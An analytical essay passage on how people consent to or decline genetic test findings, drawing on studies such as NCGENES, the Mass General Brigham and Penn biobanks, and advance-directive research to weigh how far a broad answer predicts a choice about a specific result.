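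Francke, Dijamco and colleagues (2013), in *Dealing with the unexpected*, checked how many 23andMe customers had opened their BRCA report, which the company had locked. Of 114,627 customers, 65% had opened it, compared with 67% of the 204 who carried one of the variants. This small difference suggests that the lock did not hint at the result. Female carriers opened the report more often than women in general (80% against 67%), possibly because many had relatives with cancer and a few already knew they were carriers.

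The lock was less successful at showing what people wanted. The 68 carriers who had not opened their report included 15 women, and a BRCA1 variant gives a woman roughly a 60% chance of breast cancer. Some of these carriers had presumably decided not to look, but others may not have realised they had a decision to make. Of 32 carriers who had opened the report and agreed to an interview, only 13 had known when they bought the test that it covered these variants. People who had waited before opening it said they had been unsure or busy, or had not noticed it. For a treatable disease, requiring a yes or a no would be safer than treating an unopened report as a refusal.

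### Wanting a choice without using it

Many people value being able to choose which genetic results they receive, even if they would choose to receive them all. Wade and Elliott (2017), in *Preferences for the provision of whole genome sequencing services among young adults*, surveyed 145 American students aged 18 and 19. The students rated the importance of choosing their types of result at 5.92 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they could pick from 17 named conditions and traits, 52% picked all of them.

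The students were also less willing to have their genome sequenced if a clinician would decide what to tell them (4.23, down from 5.28). This could be because they wanted to refuse some results. But the imagined clinician would report only what might improve their health, so students who wanted every result had just as much reason to object.

Wade, Shiloh and colleagues (2012), in *Preferences among diseases on a genetic susceptibility test for common health conditions*, cite a study in which only 18.6% of health care providers supported letting parents choose among diseases in newborn screening. Refusing is riskier for newborns, because a baby may need treatment at once. Adults don't always get a choice either. In MyCode, a programme run by the US health system Geisinger, participants agree to receive treatable findings and cannot select particular types, according to *Genetics Visit Uptake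 Among Individuals Receiving Clinically Actionable Genomic Screening Results*.

People may not realise that they can't choose individual conditions from a fixed set. One British couple thought they could. Other parents interviewed for *Parents’ motivations, concerns and understanding of genome sequencing* complained of "information overload" because they had to decide about that one set at the same time as their child's diagnostic test. A form should therefore say whether people can choose individual conditions, and a long list should be optional.

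Making the list optional would also save most of the time. If everyone spends a minute on a broad question that includes the answer "let me choose", and a quarter go on to spend 40 minutes on the list, the total for 10,000 people falls from 6,700 hours to about 1,800. If that quarter are the people who want only some results, the list still prevents the same six unwanted results.

### Watson's missing gene

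A person can decline to learn one specific fact and still find it out from related ones. James Watson had his APOE gene removed from his published genome to avoid learning his Alzheimer's risk. *On Jim Watson's APOE status* (Nyholt, Yu and Visscher, 2008) showed that the DNA around the gap could still reveal what was missing. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants close together on a chromosome tend to occur together.

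For example, suppose a quarter of people have the risk version of a gene, and a neighbouring variant occurs in 90% of them but only 10% of everyone else. A person with the neighbouring variant then has a 75% chance of having the risk version, and a person without it has less than a 4% chance. Using several neighbouring variants can make the prediction more accurate.

Nyholt and colleagues did not work out Watson's own status. According to *The development of large-scale de-identified biomedical databases in the age of genomics*, a statistical model later inferred it with high confidence.

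Watson's genome was public, so anyone could try to predict his APOE result. A laboratory that keeps a patient's data private can choose not to make the prediction, but the patient may still learn the result from a test done for another reason. APOE also affects cholesterol, and *Uninformed consent in nutrigenomic research* (2017) warns that diet and wellness programmes test for it without much counselling. Doctors also use the gene to judge how risky certain Alzheimer's drugs are for a patient. *Pharmacogenetics or predictive genetics?* points out that the result has implications for the patient's children, who may not have wanted to know. A locked report may not protect customers who explore their raw data either, since Alzforum's *Genetic Wild West* found 75 Alzheimer's mutations in 23andMe's raw data.

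People can also learn about their risk from relatives. The BRCA carriers whom Francke and colleagues interviewed told their families, which led at least 30 relatives to get screened and identified 13 more carriers. A man who has left his own report locked can still learn from his sister that he has about a 50% chance of carrying her variant.

When someone declines to learn a fact, a laboratory should therefore withhold it wherever it might appear. If a woman has declined to learn her Alzheimer's risk, someone has to check that her cholesterol report doesn't include her APOE type. The laboratory should promise only that it won't tell her, because it can't stop her from finding out elsewhere.

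### When to use a list, a category or exceptions

A list of named conditions works best when it is short, the conditions are familiar and people are likely to feel differently about them. A dozen items may be manageable, especially if people can complete the list at home. A longer list makes sense for someone who asks for it.

For obscure conditions that doctors can treat in broadly similar ways, asking about a category is usually better than asking about each one. Few people have separate wishes about the three types of long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder, on the ACMG list. An answer about the category can also cover a similar condition that the ACMG adds later.

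A category with named exceptions is best when people would otherwise refuse the whole category because of one or two well-known diseases. In the earlier example, the woman who valued news of dementia at −200 had to refuse the whole category and got 0. If she could exclude dementia and accept the rest, she would get 0.116, or 83% of the 0.14 she would get by answering separately about each of the four conditions. She would lose the remainder because the rest includes the muscle disease, which she would also have refused if the form had named it.

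The laboratory should offer the same exceptions to everyone. It can choose them by finding out which conditions people most often refuse to learn about while accepting the rest of the category. It will still miss some, and if it later finds a condition that someone never considered, it will have only that person's answer about the category to guide it.

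## How far an answer about a category predicts the choice about a finding

Suppose the woman with hearing loss has said yes to being told about "serious health risks", and the laboratory finds that her blood clots too easily. The form did not list clotting disorders, so the laboratory has to infer from her broad answer whether she would want to know. Transfer is how well an answer about a category predicts the person's choice about a particular finding in it.

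Her yes is a good guide if she was picturing something like a clotting disorder. If she was thinking only of cancer, it is mainly evidence about cancer. The finding also has to belong to the category as she understood it, and she may not consider a clotting tendency serious, since many people who have one never get a dangerous clot. Her circumstances should also be much the same as when she answered. If she has since become pregnant, she has a new reason to hear about clots, because pregnancy makes them more likely.

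When people's later choices don't match their earlier answers, the cause can be hard to identify because most studies vary several possible causes at once. The person may want one thing for the category and another for the finding, both at the same moment. Researchers can detect this by asking both questions in one sitting. The person may also have changed their mind, which researchers can detect by asking the same question twice, months apart. Or the mismatch may arise because the earlier question was hypothetical. People may say yes to an imaginary offer and hesitate over a real one, even if it comes the next day in the same words.

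### Six categories in North Carolina

NCGENES, a sequencing study run from the University of North Carolina, came closer than most studies to following people from an answer to a choice. It sequenced patients' exomes, the parts of the genome that code for proteins, to look for the cause of their suspected genetic disorders. Patients got their diagnostic results 6 to 12 months after enrolling. The researchers then offered six more categories of results, all with little or no medical use, to a randomly chosen half of the adults in whom they had found nothing treatable besides the original disorder.

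Before their visit, these patients received a brochure with examples from each category and space to write down reasons for and against learning about it. At the visit, a geneticist and a genetic counsellor spent about 20 minutes going through the categories. An interviewer then asked how likely the patients were to decide to learn any of these results. Those who answered "probably" or "definitely" said which categories interested them. *The who, what and why of research participants' intentions* (Rini, Khan and colleagues, 2018) reports the answers of 152 patients. The last column of the table shows the share interested in each category divided by the 76% who intended to learn at least something.

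| Category | Example | Most likely result | All patients | Patients who said yes to "any" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common diseases | Diabetes | Roughly average risk | 61% | 80% |
| Response to medicines | A blood thinner | Roughly average response | 63% | 83% |
| Carrier status | Cystic fibrosis | Four to eight positive results | 61% | 80% |
| Alzheimer's disease (APOE) | | Roughly average risk | 61% | 80% |
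| Rare genetic diseases | Polycystic kidney disease | Normal | 55% | 72% |
| Severe diseases of the brain and nerves | ALS, a fatal loss of muscle control | Normal | 49% | 64% |

This comparison isolates the effect of breadth, because the patients answered both questions in the same interview. Half of those who said yes wanted all six categories. The other half wanted about three each, in many different combinations. If the laboratory had treated every yes as covering all six categories, it would have been wrong roughly a quarter of the time on average, and more than a third of the time for the severe brain diseases. A question about "any" of the results invites people to say yes when they want only some, so a question about all of them might have done better. Because the patients chose only among categories, the figures don't show whether they would have chosen differently for two diseases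 in the same category, such as polycystic kidney disease and a clotting disorder, which the brochure listed as rare genetic diseases.

How much people expected to regret each choice best predicted what they intended. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their likely regret at 3.6 on average for not learning a result and 2.3 for learning it. Each extra point of expected regret at not learning multiplied the odds of interest by 1.6 to 2.2, depending on the category. Age, sex, income and diagnosis made little difference.

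The wording of the regret questions probably widened that gap. The question about not learning asked patients to imagine getting a health problem that the information "could have prepared you for or helped you avoid". Patients could have prepared for the severe brain diseases but not avoided them. Expected regret therefore depends on which finding a person imagines. If someone says yes for fear of missing a useful warning, that answer is weak evidence that they would want to learn a finding that doesn't provide one.

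### From intending to asking

Patients had to telephone the study office to get any of these results. The laboratory would analyse only the categories they requested, and the team told them it had not yet looked, so the offer could not reveal anything about the results. Patients could hear about common diseases and medicines by telephone, but the next three categories required a visit. The severe brain diseases required a second call and a second visit.

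*Factors influencing NCGENES research participants' requests for non-medically actionable secondary findings* (Roche, Griesemer and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 50 of 155 patients (32%) requested any of these findings. Among those who had intended to ask, 42% did. None of those who had not intended to ask did so. This may overstate how reliable a "no" is, because patients who came to want the results had to call for them, and anyone who did nothing, even because they forgot about the offer, counted as sticking to a "no".

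Six months later, 70 patients had intended to ask but had not done so, and 36 of them gave a main reason.

| Main reason for not asking | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Had second thoughts about the value of the results | 15 |
| Too busy, or forgot | 9 |
| Misunderstood how to ask | 7 |
| Worried about the emotional burden | 5 |

Twenty of the 36 had apparently changed their minds, and the other 16 may still have wanted the results. Adding those 16 to the 50 who asked gives 66 patients, or 43% of the total. If the 34 who gave no reason also still wanted them, the share would be 65%. So after six months, the share of patients who wanted at least one category was probably well below the 76% who had intended to ask and well above the 32% who did. These bounds assume that the patients' explanations were accurate, but it may be easier to tell a researcher "I changed my mind" than "I forgot".

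The drop from intention to request combines the effects of time, a real offer and effort. The breadth of the question can't explain it, because the intentions and the requests concerned the same six categories. The mix of categories patients wanted changed much less than the number of patients. Of those who asked, 54% wanted all six, compared with 50% of those who had intended to ask. The Alzheimer's result was the most popular request, wanted by 88% of those who asked, but in the Columbia survey Alzheimer's was one of the two diseases that people most often singled out for refusal. Roche and colleagues point out that most of the other conditions were unfamiliar to their patients. People probably feel more strongly about a disease they know, whether they want the result or not.

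Even a real request is an imperfect guide to what someone would want after a bad result. The patients who asked about severe brain diseases knew that the most likely answer was "normal". Twenty-four of the 27 were serious enough to make the second telephone call, but some may have been seeking reassurance. A person can reasonably accept a small risk of terrible news for a large chance of relief and still regret asking.

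People who agree to hear a result do not always agree to other uses of it. Although 95% of participants had agreed to hear diagnostic and treatable findings, only 28% of the 40 patients who learned a laboratory-confirmed result let the hospital add it to their medical record.

### Why effort is a poor measure of a wish

*Approaches to carrier testing and results disclosure in translational genomics research* (Porter, Kauffman and colleagues, 2018) compared 11 American sequencing projects that reported carrier results, which show whether a person has variants that could make their children ill. Nine of the projects gave participants a choice. In eight of them, 85% to 100% of participants were willing to receive some or all of these results, but in the ninth only 27% were.

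Porter and colleagues do not name the ninth project, but it is almost certainly NCGENES. Its participants first received their diagnostic and treatable results, then had to call if they wanted other categories analyzed, including carrier status and APOE. The list of projects includes the University of North Carolina. The numbers also fit. Porter and colleagues report that 88% of the people who asked for anything in the ninth project wanted carrier results, and 88% of the 32% who asked in NCGENES is 28%.

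In the interviews, 61% of people in North Carolina had said they wanted their carrier status, so the difference does not show that they were less interested in it. The telephone call is an obvious explanation for much of the difference. Porter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer people took up carrier screening when they had to respond to a letter than when a clinic offered it during a visit. But NCGENES also differed in other ways. Its staff told patients that the value of the results was controversial, and the patients already had the results they came for. Their average age was 47, when many people have finished having children.

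A person who has to make an effort to get a result may not ask for it even if she would like to know. The laboratory wants to know whether hearing the result would be worth more than 0 to her, on the scale used earlier. But if the trouble of calling the office is worth −3 to her, she will call only if the result is worth more than 3. If she doesn't call, the result could be worth −10 to her, or +2. The laboratory would be right to withhold it in the first case and wrong in the second, but cannot tell which applies.

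Effort can also lead people to accept news they don't want. If a doctor is waiting with a form, a person may accept news worth −1 to her because saying no would be awkward. The NCGENES design spared people from having to decline in front of a clinician. Some of the other projects may not have, in which case their figures of 85% to 100% could be too high.

A hurdle is rarely equally high for everyone, which makes it an unfair measure of how strongly people want something. In NCGENES, people who were more anxious or depressed were slightly less likely to request results (a correlation of −.18), and people who understood the results better were slightly more likely to request them (.17). Distress and understanding were almost unrelated to what people intended (−.05 and .05). The correlations with requests are weak, and neither clearly remained after Roche and colleagues took other factors into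 account, but they suggest that a telephone call selects partly for energy and understanding.

Distance and employment mattered less than the researchers had expected. Patients who lived further from the clinic were no less likely to act on their intentions, but the estimate for employment was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

### Scores for avoiding information in general

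If some people generally avoid bad news and others seek it, a laboratory could use a short personality questionnaire to help interpret a person's answer about a broad category. Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020) built one in *Measuring Information Preferences*. Most of its 13 questions describe a situation and ask whether the person would want to know something about their health, their money or how others see them. Answers range from 1 ("definitely don't want to know") to 4 ("definitely want to know").

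Answers varied about as much as they did in Germany and Spain, although fewer people refused the information. In the second of three studies, 18% of people did not want to know how much their theatre tickets had cost, and 46% did not want to know how much they would have made from a different retirement fund. Among the health questions, 20% did not want to know whether they had a high risk of Alzheimer's disease, 23% did not want to know how much lasting damage stress had done to their body, and 37% did not want an estimate of how long they would live. So at least 17% of people answered differently about Alzheimer's disease and life expectancy, two questions that could easily share the category "my future health".

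That study also had about 500 people answer the same 13 questions twice, four weeks apart. Their average scores on the two occasions had a correlation of .64 (.67 for the health questions). Because the questions were the same, breadth could not have caused the differences, though careless answers could have. A broad answer is unlikely to predict a choice about a particular finding better than it predicts the same person's answer to the same question a month later.

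In the third study, 1,459 people answered the questionnaire and also decided whether to visit websites with real information. The questionnaire and one of the decisions were two weeks apart. The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to accept the information for each extra point on part of the questionnaire. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Questions about | Retirement income | Risk of burnout | Personality, judged from a photo | Men's and women's pay | Local effects of climate change |
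| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15* | 6 |
| Health | −2 | 11* | 2 | −1 | 8* |
| How others see them | −2 | 10* | 6 | 9* | 4 |

People's answers about health predicted whether they wanted to know their risk of burnout, but their answers about how others saw them predicted it nearly as well. Their answers about money did not clearly predict whether they would look up their retirement income. Only about 300 people made each choice, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, answers about the same subject as the choice did not consistently predict it better than answers about other subjects. The scores explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in choices.

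Some of this weakness may be due to the choices themselves. People may decline to visit a website out of fear, boredom or a wish to finish the survey, and some may have declined the personality website because it required a photograph. Timing also made a large difference. People were randomly assigned to see the burnout website in the first or second round of the survey, and 74% declined it in the first, compared with 50% in the second. That gap is about as large as the effect of a one-point difference in the overall questionnaire score.

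In 2016, the psychologists Howell and Shepperd published a more adaptable scale made up of general statements with a gap to fill in, such as "I would rather not know ____". Ho and colleagues filled the gap with "my health", "my finances" and "how others perceive me". People who scored high for avoidance on this scale tended to score low for wanting information on the 13 questions, so the two measure related things. But only the 13 questions predicted who would visit the websites, and they did so weakly. Ho and colleagues were testing their own scale against a rival, so it would be good for others to repeat the comparison. The result fits the idea that people answer differently when they can picture something concrete.

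Other researchers can make the statements as narrow as they like. Siebenhaar, Köther and Alpers (2020) adapted the scale to a single subject in their *COVID-19 Information Avoidance Scale*, with statements such as "I limit the amount of information I receive about COVID-19". For genetic findings, researchers could fill the gap with "my inherited health risks" to ask about a category, or "whether I carry the Huntington's mutation" to ask about a specific fact. Asking the same people both versions in one sitting would measure the effect of breadth without changing anything else.

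A patient's general score for avoiding information is too weak a predictor to justify overriding what they have said about a category. The questionnaire barely predicts which websites people visit, so scoring as an avoider is not a good reason for a laboratory to withhold someone's cancer risk.

### Instructions for the end of life

Doctors have dealt with a similar problem for longer in advance directives, documents in which people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Doctors then have to apply a general instruction such as "no heroic measures" to a decision about a particular ventilator or feeding tube, when the patient can't answer further questions. The laboratory could ask again, but the question might give away the result.

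*Advance directives for medical care* reports outpatients' answers to questions about life-sustaining treatments in four imagined situations. They refused 57% of the treatments if in a coma with a chance of recovery, 79% if they had dementia, 85% if in a persistent vegetative state, and 87% if they had dementia and a terminal illness. At least three in ten answers must therefore have differed between the first situation and the last. Answers varied little from one treatment to another, even when the treatments were very different.

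Refusing one treatment would thus have predicted a person's choices about other treatments in the same situation fairly well, but their choice about the same treatment in another situation less well. People seem to have cared most about the life they would be left with. This gives some support to grouping genetic findings by what they would mean for a person's future rather than by organ or type of test. The parallel is loose, since refusing a ventilator differs from refusing news. As with genetic results, age and health could not usefully predict what a particular person wanted.

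General instructions can also fail because they are too indefinite to guide a particular decision. *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?* examined roughly 700 directives in the records of seriously ill patients. Two thirds were legal papers appointing someone to decide for the patient, and most of the rest were standard living wills. Only 36 contained specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and only 22 of those said to forgo it in the patient's current situation. Treatment matched the instruction in nine of the 22 cases. In two others, patients may have changed their minds after talking to hospital staff. The study shows that the general statements seldom gave doctors anything definite to follow, not that they would have predicted the patients' choices badly.

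People who know which illness they have often prefer more specific forms. In *The HIV-Specific Advance Directive*, Singer, Thiel and colleagues (1997) gave 101 people with HIV both a general living will and one written for their disease, and 77% preferred the specific one. This preference isn't evidence that the specific form better predicts later choices. People with HIV also had a good idea of which complications to think about, whereas someone having a genome sequenced could have any of hundreds of conditions.

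The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) argues in *Advance care planning standards could be improved by giving patients more flexibility* that increasingly detailed directives may run counter to what many older people want. Some may prefer to state a general aim and leave the rest to someone they trust. A broad yes to genetic findings can also be a way of leaving the details to someone trusted, and it then covers more than the findings the person had in mind.

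Even carefully written instructions can go out of date. CHEST Physician's *Impossible choices* cites a systematic review in which 10 of 25 studies found that most patients' goals for end-of-life care were inconsistent over time. Clinicians found more changes when they asked more often, perhaps partly because they had more chances to notice one. The article also describes a patient who cared more about comfort once he was severely short of breath. Most people who answer a question about genetic findings are not getting steadily sicker, so their wishes may be more stable. But a birth, a diagnosis or a death in the family can change what they would do with the news.

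### How much weight to give an answer

A person's answer about a category is strong evidence of what they would choose for its typical members, meaning the conditions that the form named or that most people would think of when they read the label. If someone said yes to "treatable risks of cancer and heart disease", the laboratory can be fairly confident that they would want to be told about a BRCA1 variant.

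An answer about a category is weaker evidence about a borderline finding than about one that clearly belongs. If two specialists disagree about whether a condition belongs in the category, the person may well have left it out. One check is to reread the question as a stranger would and ask whether the finding would be a surprise under that heading. Findings added after the person answered call for similar caution. A newly added gene may cause a disease very like the others, in which case little has changed, or it may be the first on the list to cause a disease that doctors can only partly treat.

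A yes to a category is least reliable for the worst news in it. In North Carolina, a yes held for results about medicines in 83% of patients but for results about severe brain diseases in only 64%. People can also refuse a whole category because they dread one disease in it, like the invented woman whose mother had died of dementia, so a no is least reliable for the mildest and most useful news.

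The laboratory should also record when and how it got the answer, because a yes from last month is better evidence of what a person wants now than a yes from before they had children. The method matters because choosing no on a form is evidence of a refusal, while not making a telephone call hardly is.

By these standards, the yes from the woman with hearing loss is weaker evidence about her clotting tendency than it would be about a cancer risk. The disorder is a borderline "serious" risk, and she may not have thought of it when she answered. But she would probably still want to know about it, because it is far from the worst news in the category and doctors can do something about it. Her yes would be a much less reliable guide to her choice if the laboratory had found the early dementia.

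## Asking again once something has been found

If the laboratory has found the early dementia, it has good reason to doubt that the woman's yes to "serious health risks" covers it. It could ask her again, but asking would now reveal that it had found something. One way to soften this is staged disclosure, in which it tells her a little at a time and lets her stop at each step. Another is to send the same question to people about whom it found nothing. Research teams in Boston, Philadelphia and Oxford have tried these methods, though only with diseases that doctors can do something about.

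### A letter, a call and an appointment

The Mass General Brigham Biobank in Boston stores blood samples from hospital patients for research. Blout Zawatsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Returning actionable genomic results in a research biobank*, describe how its staff searched the genetic data of 36,417 participants for variants in 59 genes linked to actionable diseases and found them in 425 people. Some had died and others already knew about their variants, which left 293 to tell.

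The 293 had no chance to refuse results in advance. According to the consent form, the biobank would try to contact people about results "of high medical importance", and anyone who objected could avoid this only by not joining. On average, 3.4 years passed between consent and contact, and the telephone script includes a passage for people who don't remember joining.

Disclosure took three steps. First, the person received a letter saying that experts had judged a genetic result "actionable" and that a health professional would be in touch. The letter did not name a disease or mention any way to decline the call. Next, a genetic counsellor telephoned and asked whether the person wanted to hear more. If so, the counsellor named the condition, such as a hereditary colon cancer syndrome, but not the gene. The counsellor then explained the consequences for privacy, insurance and relatives, and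 asked whether the person wanted a clinical laboratory to confirm the result, usually from a new saliva sample. Finally, a doctor explained the confirmed result at an appointment, on average 88 days after the call.

The table shows what someone with a cancer variant could have worked out at each step if they knew the biobank's overall figures.

| What the person has received | Chance of an actionable finding they didn't know about | Chance of such a finding about cancer |
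| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The letter | about 98% | about 36% |
| The call | about 98% | about 98% |
| The confirmed result | certain | certain, with the gene named |

The letter raised the probability of a cancer finding more than a hundredfold, and the call then raised it less than threefold. So most of the information, measured in bits, leaked through the letter, the only step nobody could refuse. The call may still have been more upsetting, since it turned a one-in-three chance of a cancer risk into near certainty.

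The word "actionable" also revealed some information, though this was mostly reassuring because it ruled out Huntington's disease and other conditions that doctors can't treat. If the woman with hearing loss got such a letter, she could conclude that she had either the cancer risk (67%) or the heart risk (33%). She would want to know about either one, so the hint would not harm her.

The biobank was right to check its results before writing to anyone. Genotyping, its cheaper method of reading DNA, had wrongly flagged 302 of 673 samples, so without a second test nearly half the letters would have alarmed people for no reason. After that check, a clinical laboratory confirmed 159 of the 162 results it tested.

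People who heard nothing, on the other hand, learned very little from that. Among participants whose DNA the biobank also sequenced, 2.5% had a reportable variant, and genotyping had missed 72% of these carriers. At those rates, a genotyped person who never got a letter still had about a 1.8% chance of carrying a reportable variant.

### Why people stopped

The staff reached 256 of the 293 people, and 96 of those (37.5%) stopped before getting a confirmed result.

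| Type of finding | People reached | Said no | Stopped responding | Total who stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 95 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 31.6% |
| Heart conditions | 92 | 19.6% | 17.4% | 37.0% |
| Inherited high cholesterol | 55 | 34.5% | 18.2% | 52.7% |
| Other | 14 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| All | 256 | 25.4% | 12.1% | 37.5% |

Cholesterol put off more people than cancer did, probably because many people with inherited high cholesterol already know that their cholesterol is high. If people had stopped mainly out of dread, cancer should have put off more of them. Interviews with 24 of those who stopped also suggest that dread was not the main reason. The most common reasons were that the result seemed irrelevant, largely because people knew they had the condition, and that they had more pressing health problems. People mentioned fear of bad news less often, though the interviews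 may understate it, since someone who dreads the subject has little reason to agree to a twenty-minute interview about it.

Many of the 96 had also heard most of the news before they declined. Blout Zawatsky and colleagues write that staff had already alerted them to a variant for cancer, heart disease or high cholesterol. They turned down a saliva kit, a clinical test and a doctor's appointment. Some may have worried about the cost, because the letter said their insurance would be billed for repeating the test, although the telephone script said the study would pay.

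An Australian biobank instead told people their research result first and offered clinical confirmation afterwards. *Opportunistic genomic screening of healthy controls in an Australian biobank* reports that all 27 people whom the staff reached chose to hear the result, and seven of them then declined confirmation. The numbers are small and the programmes differed in other ways, but the results fit the idea that many people in Boston were avoiding the extra steps more than the information. The 37.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would rather not know.

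### The case for giving everyone a hint

In *Reevaluating the "right not to know" in genomics research*, Gold and Green (2022) argue that all genetic research projects should work roughly like the one in Boston, which Green helped to lead. People who say no when they join a study rarely get another chance to answer, although medicine and their own lives may change. They may also misjudge what they are refusing. A woman with breast cancer in her family might say no because she thinks that removing her breasts is the only way to act on a BRCA1 result, when she could have regular scans instead.

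On this view, people can choose well only when they have something definite to choose about. Gold and Green trace the idea to Vayena and Tasioulas's *Genetic incidental findings* (2013). Telling people about a particular disease when they can decide what to do about it protects their autonomy, and may enrich it. They can still decline the details, and Gold and Green take the 37.5% in Boston as evidence that people feel free to do so. Anyone who objects even to a hint can stay out of the study. Gold and Green accept that this option doesn't carry over to ordinary medical care, where a patient who stays away may miss a diagnosis.

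The obvious objection is that a person who wanted no hint gets one as soon as the letter arrives. Being able to stop protects her only from what the laboratory has not yet said. Suppose the laboratory tells the woman with hearing loss that it has found a serious health risk, without saying whether doctors can treat it. According to the earlier table of chances and values, hearing more is now worth +5.3 to her on average, so she sensibly says yes. If she then learns that her condition is untreatable, she will want to stop, but she will already know that she has either the muscle disease or the dementia.

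Joining a biobank is also not good evidence that someone has agreed to a hint. The warning takes up a few lines of a six-page form, and some people later forget that they joined at all. The Boston surveys leave unclear whether the hint did harm. Only one of the 57 people who answered a month after getting their result regretted their decision, but the survey did not include those who had stopped. Staff noticed no distress among the people they contacted, but they did not reach everyone.

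In the NIH registry, 1.9% refused in advance, and about half of the refusers who answered a later survey accepted when asked again. At those rates, roughly five of the 256 people in Boston would have refused in advance. Two or three of them would have missed news that they would later have accepted, and the others would have learned nothing at all, as they wanted. Missing a treatable finding is usually worse than getting an unwelcome hint, so the letter seems defensible when every finding is treatable. The argument is much weaker for untreatable diseases, since more people would refuse and they would lose less by not hearing.

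### Consent in stages

A milder version of the Boston approach also lets people refuse the first step. Appelbaum, Parens and colleagues (2014), in *Models of Consent to Return of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research*, compare several ways of getting consent. In staged consent, researchers mention briefly at enrolment that they might find something, and give a full explanation and a choice only if they do. In mandatory return, people must agree to receive certain results in order to take part. The Boston programme combined the two, since people had to accept the hint but could decline the details.

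Staged consent spares most people a long explanation of findings they will never have, and people who do have a finding hear about current treatments instead of those available when they joined. But if researchers return only to people with a finding, the second conversation reveals that something was found, as the Boston letter did. An extra question at enrolment ("May we contact you if we find something?") would let people refuse that contact at a time when being asked reveals nothing.

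Even a carefully worded invitation can reveal that something has been found. *The Estonian Biobank's journey from biobanking to personalized medicine* explains that the biobank's invitations offer people their genetic results without mentioning any high-risk finding, and that participants must consent in writing before they learn more. If only people with a finding get such an invitation, recipients who know this can infer that they have one. *Ethical, legal and social/societal implications (ELSI) of recall-by-genotype (RbG) and genotype-driven-research (GDR)*, a review of studies that invite people back because of their genes, reports that some recipients asked whether the researchers had found something wrong with them. Others wondered whether they had been invited for comparison, or saw the invitation as just another study.

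### Inviting people who have nothing to hear

The Penn Medicine BioBank in Philadelphia had promised its participants actionable results without saying which ones or how to decline them. *A randomized study of digital versus genetic counselor return of actionable genetic research results* (Godbole, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large trial there handles this. The first letter goes to people with a finding and to "procedural controls", who have none. It says that researchers may find actionable results and will return any they find, and that recipients can opt out by telephone or online. It also links to an explanation of the kinds of results and what they could mean.

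At least four weeks later, the biobank randomly chooses whether each carrier who has not opted out will get their result from a website or a genetic counsellor. It then sends these carriers a second letter, which tells them that researchers have found something, explains how they can get the result, and gives them another chance to refuse. Controls get no second letter, but the biobank records any refusal in case it finds something about them later.

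According to the protocol, the controls allow participants to learn about the programme and opt out before anyone notifies them of a result. If the first letter went only to carriers, it would itself notify them of a result. The controls therefore act as decoys, though the protocol doesn't call them that or discuss what recipients might infer.

How well the controls work depends on how many there are. The protocol allows the trial to contact up to 2,500 people but gives no ratio of controls to carriers. The grant abstract, NIH RePORTER's *RESPECT3*, describes a plan for 625 people with results and 625 controls. With one control per carrier, a recipient who knows the design should put their chance of having a finding at 50%. If their chance was about 2.5% before the letter, as among the sequenced participants in Boston, it has risen twentyfold. Without controls it would have risen fortyfold.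 One control per carrier therefore reduces the information the letter reveals by one bit, from 5.3 to 4.3. If the trial sent all 2,500 invitations and only 625 went to carriers, a recipient's chance of having a finding would be 25%.

Most recipients probably don't know what share of them have a finding, since the protocol doesn't list it among the things the first letter tells people. Someone who assumes that every participant got the letter will not worry, but that assumption is wrong, and anyone could find this out by looking up the trial. A carrier who opts out and later learns about the design is left thinking there is a 50% chance that they have a finding.

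### What happened in the pilots

The Philadelphia team first tried the method on 130 carriers and 130 controls. Bradbury, Wood and colleagues (2024) report in the conference abstract *P880* that five people (2%) opted out after the first letter, three of them carriers. This does not suggest that carriers guessed their status, but five people are too few to tell. The larger trial will also compare how often carriers and controls opt out. Since both groups get the same first letter, a clear difference would suggest that carriers knew something more, perhaps from their family history.

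The 2% almost certainly understates how many people would have refused if they had considered the question. Only 15.3% of recipients, about 40 people, completed the online explanation after the first letter. All five who opted out had looked at it. Five out of 40 is one in eight, but that probably overstates the share who would refuse, because people who want to refuse have more reason to log in. For most recipients, we know only that they didn't respond.

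After the second letter, 41.6% of the carriers completed the explanation. People paid more attention once they knew the letter concerned them, which supports Gold and Green's view that real choices get more thought. This also shows a drawback of using decoys, since a letter that reveals almost nothing is easy to ignore.

*Facilitating return of actionable genetic research results from a biobank repository* (Phung, Wood and colleagues, 2024) gives the final outcome for the 113 carriers who were still eligible.

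| Outcome | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received their result | 52 | 46.0% |
| Actively declined | 5 | 4.4% |
| Passively declined | 34 | 30.1% |
| Could not be reached | 22 | 19.5% |

Explicit refusals were rare here too. Of the 91 people the staff reached, 5 (5.5%) refused, compared with 25.4% in Boston. The early chance to opt out may explain some of the difference, but not much, because only three carriers had used it. The two teams may also have distinguished refusing from not responding in different ways.

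An earlier Oxford study, *Secondary findings in inherited heart conditions* (Ormondroyd, Harper and colleagues, 2020), also hid the results from its own staff. The researchers sent letters to carriers of heart disease variants and to matched controls, and invited those who did not opt out to a clinic visit. The examining doctors did not know who carried a variant until they had recorded their opinion, so staff could not give a result away by their tone or by pressing carriers harder to come.

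Two of the 20 carriers opted out, and another 14 declined the invitation or did not answer it, so only four attended. One carrier later said she had assumed she had no variant because her heart tests were normal. Only two of the ten participants interviewed remembered that the invitation had come in two stages. Decoys may therefore leave carriers too relaxed, which is a drawback when the finding is treatable.

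People may also dislike invitations that are too vague. In an Italian study of Parkinson's disease variants, researchers told 51 participants which disease they were studying but not who carried a variant. *Participant perspective on the recall-by-genotype research approach* reports that participants accepted not knowing their own status but thought it important to know the disease. With enough decoys, a laboratory can name the disease without revealing much about anyone, though the name alone may worry people who had never thought about the disease.

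### The doctor who already knows

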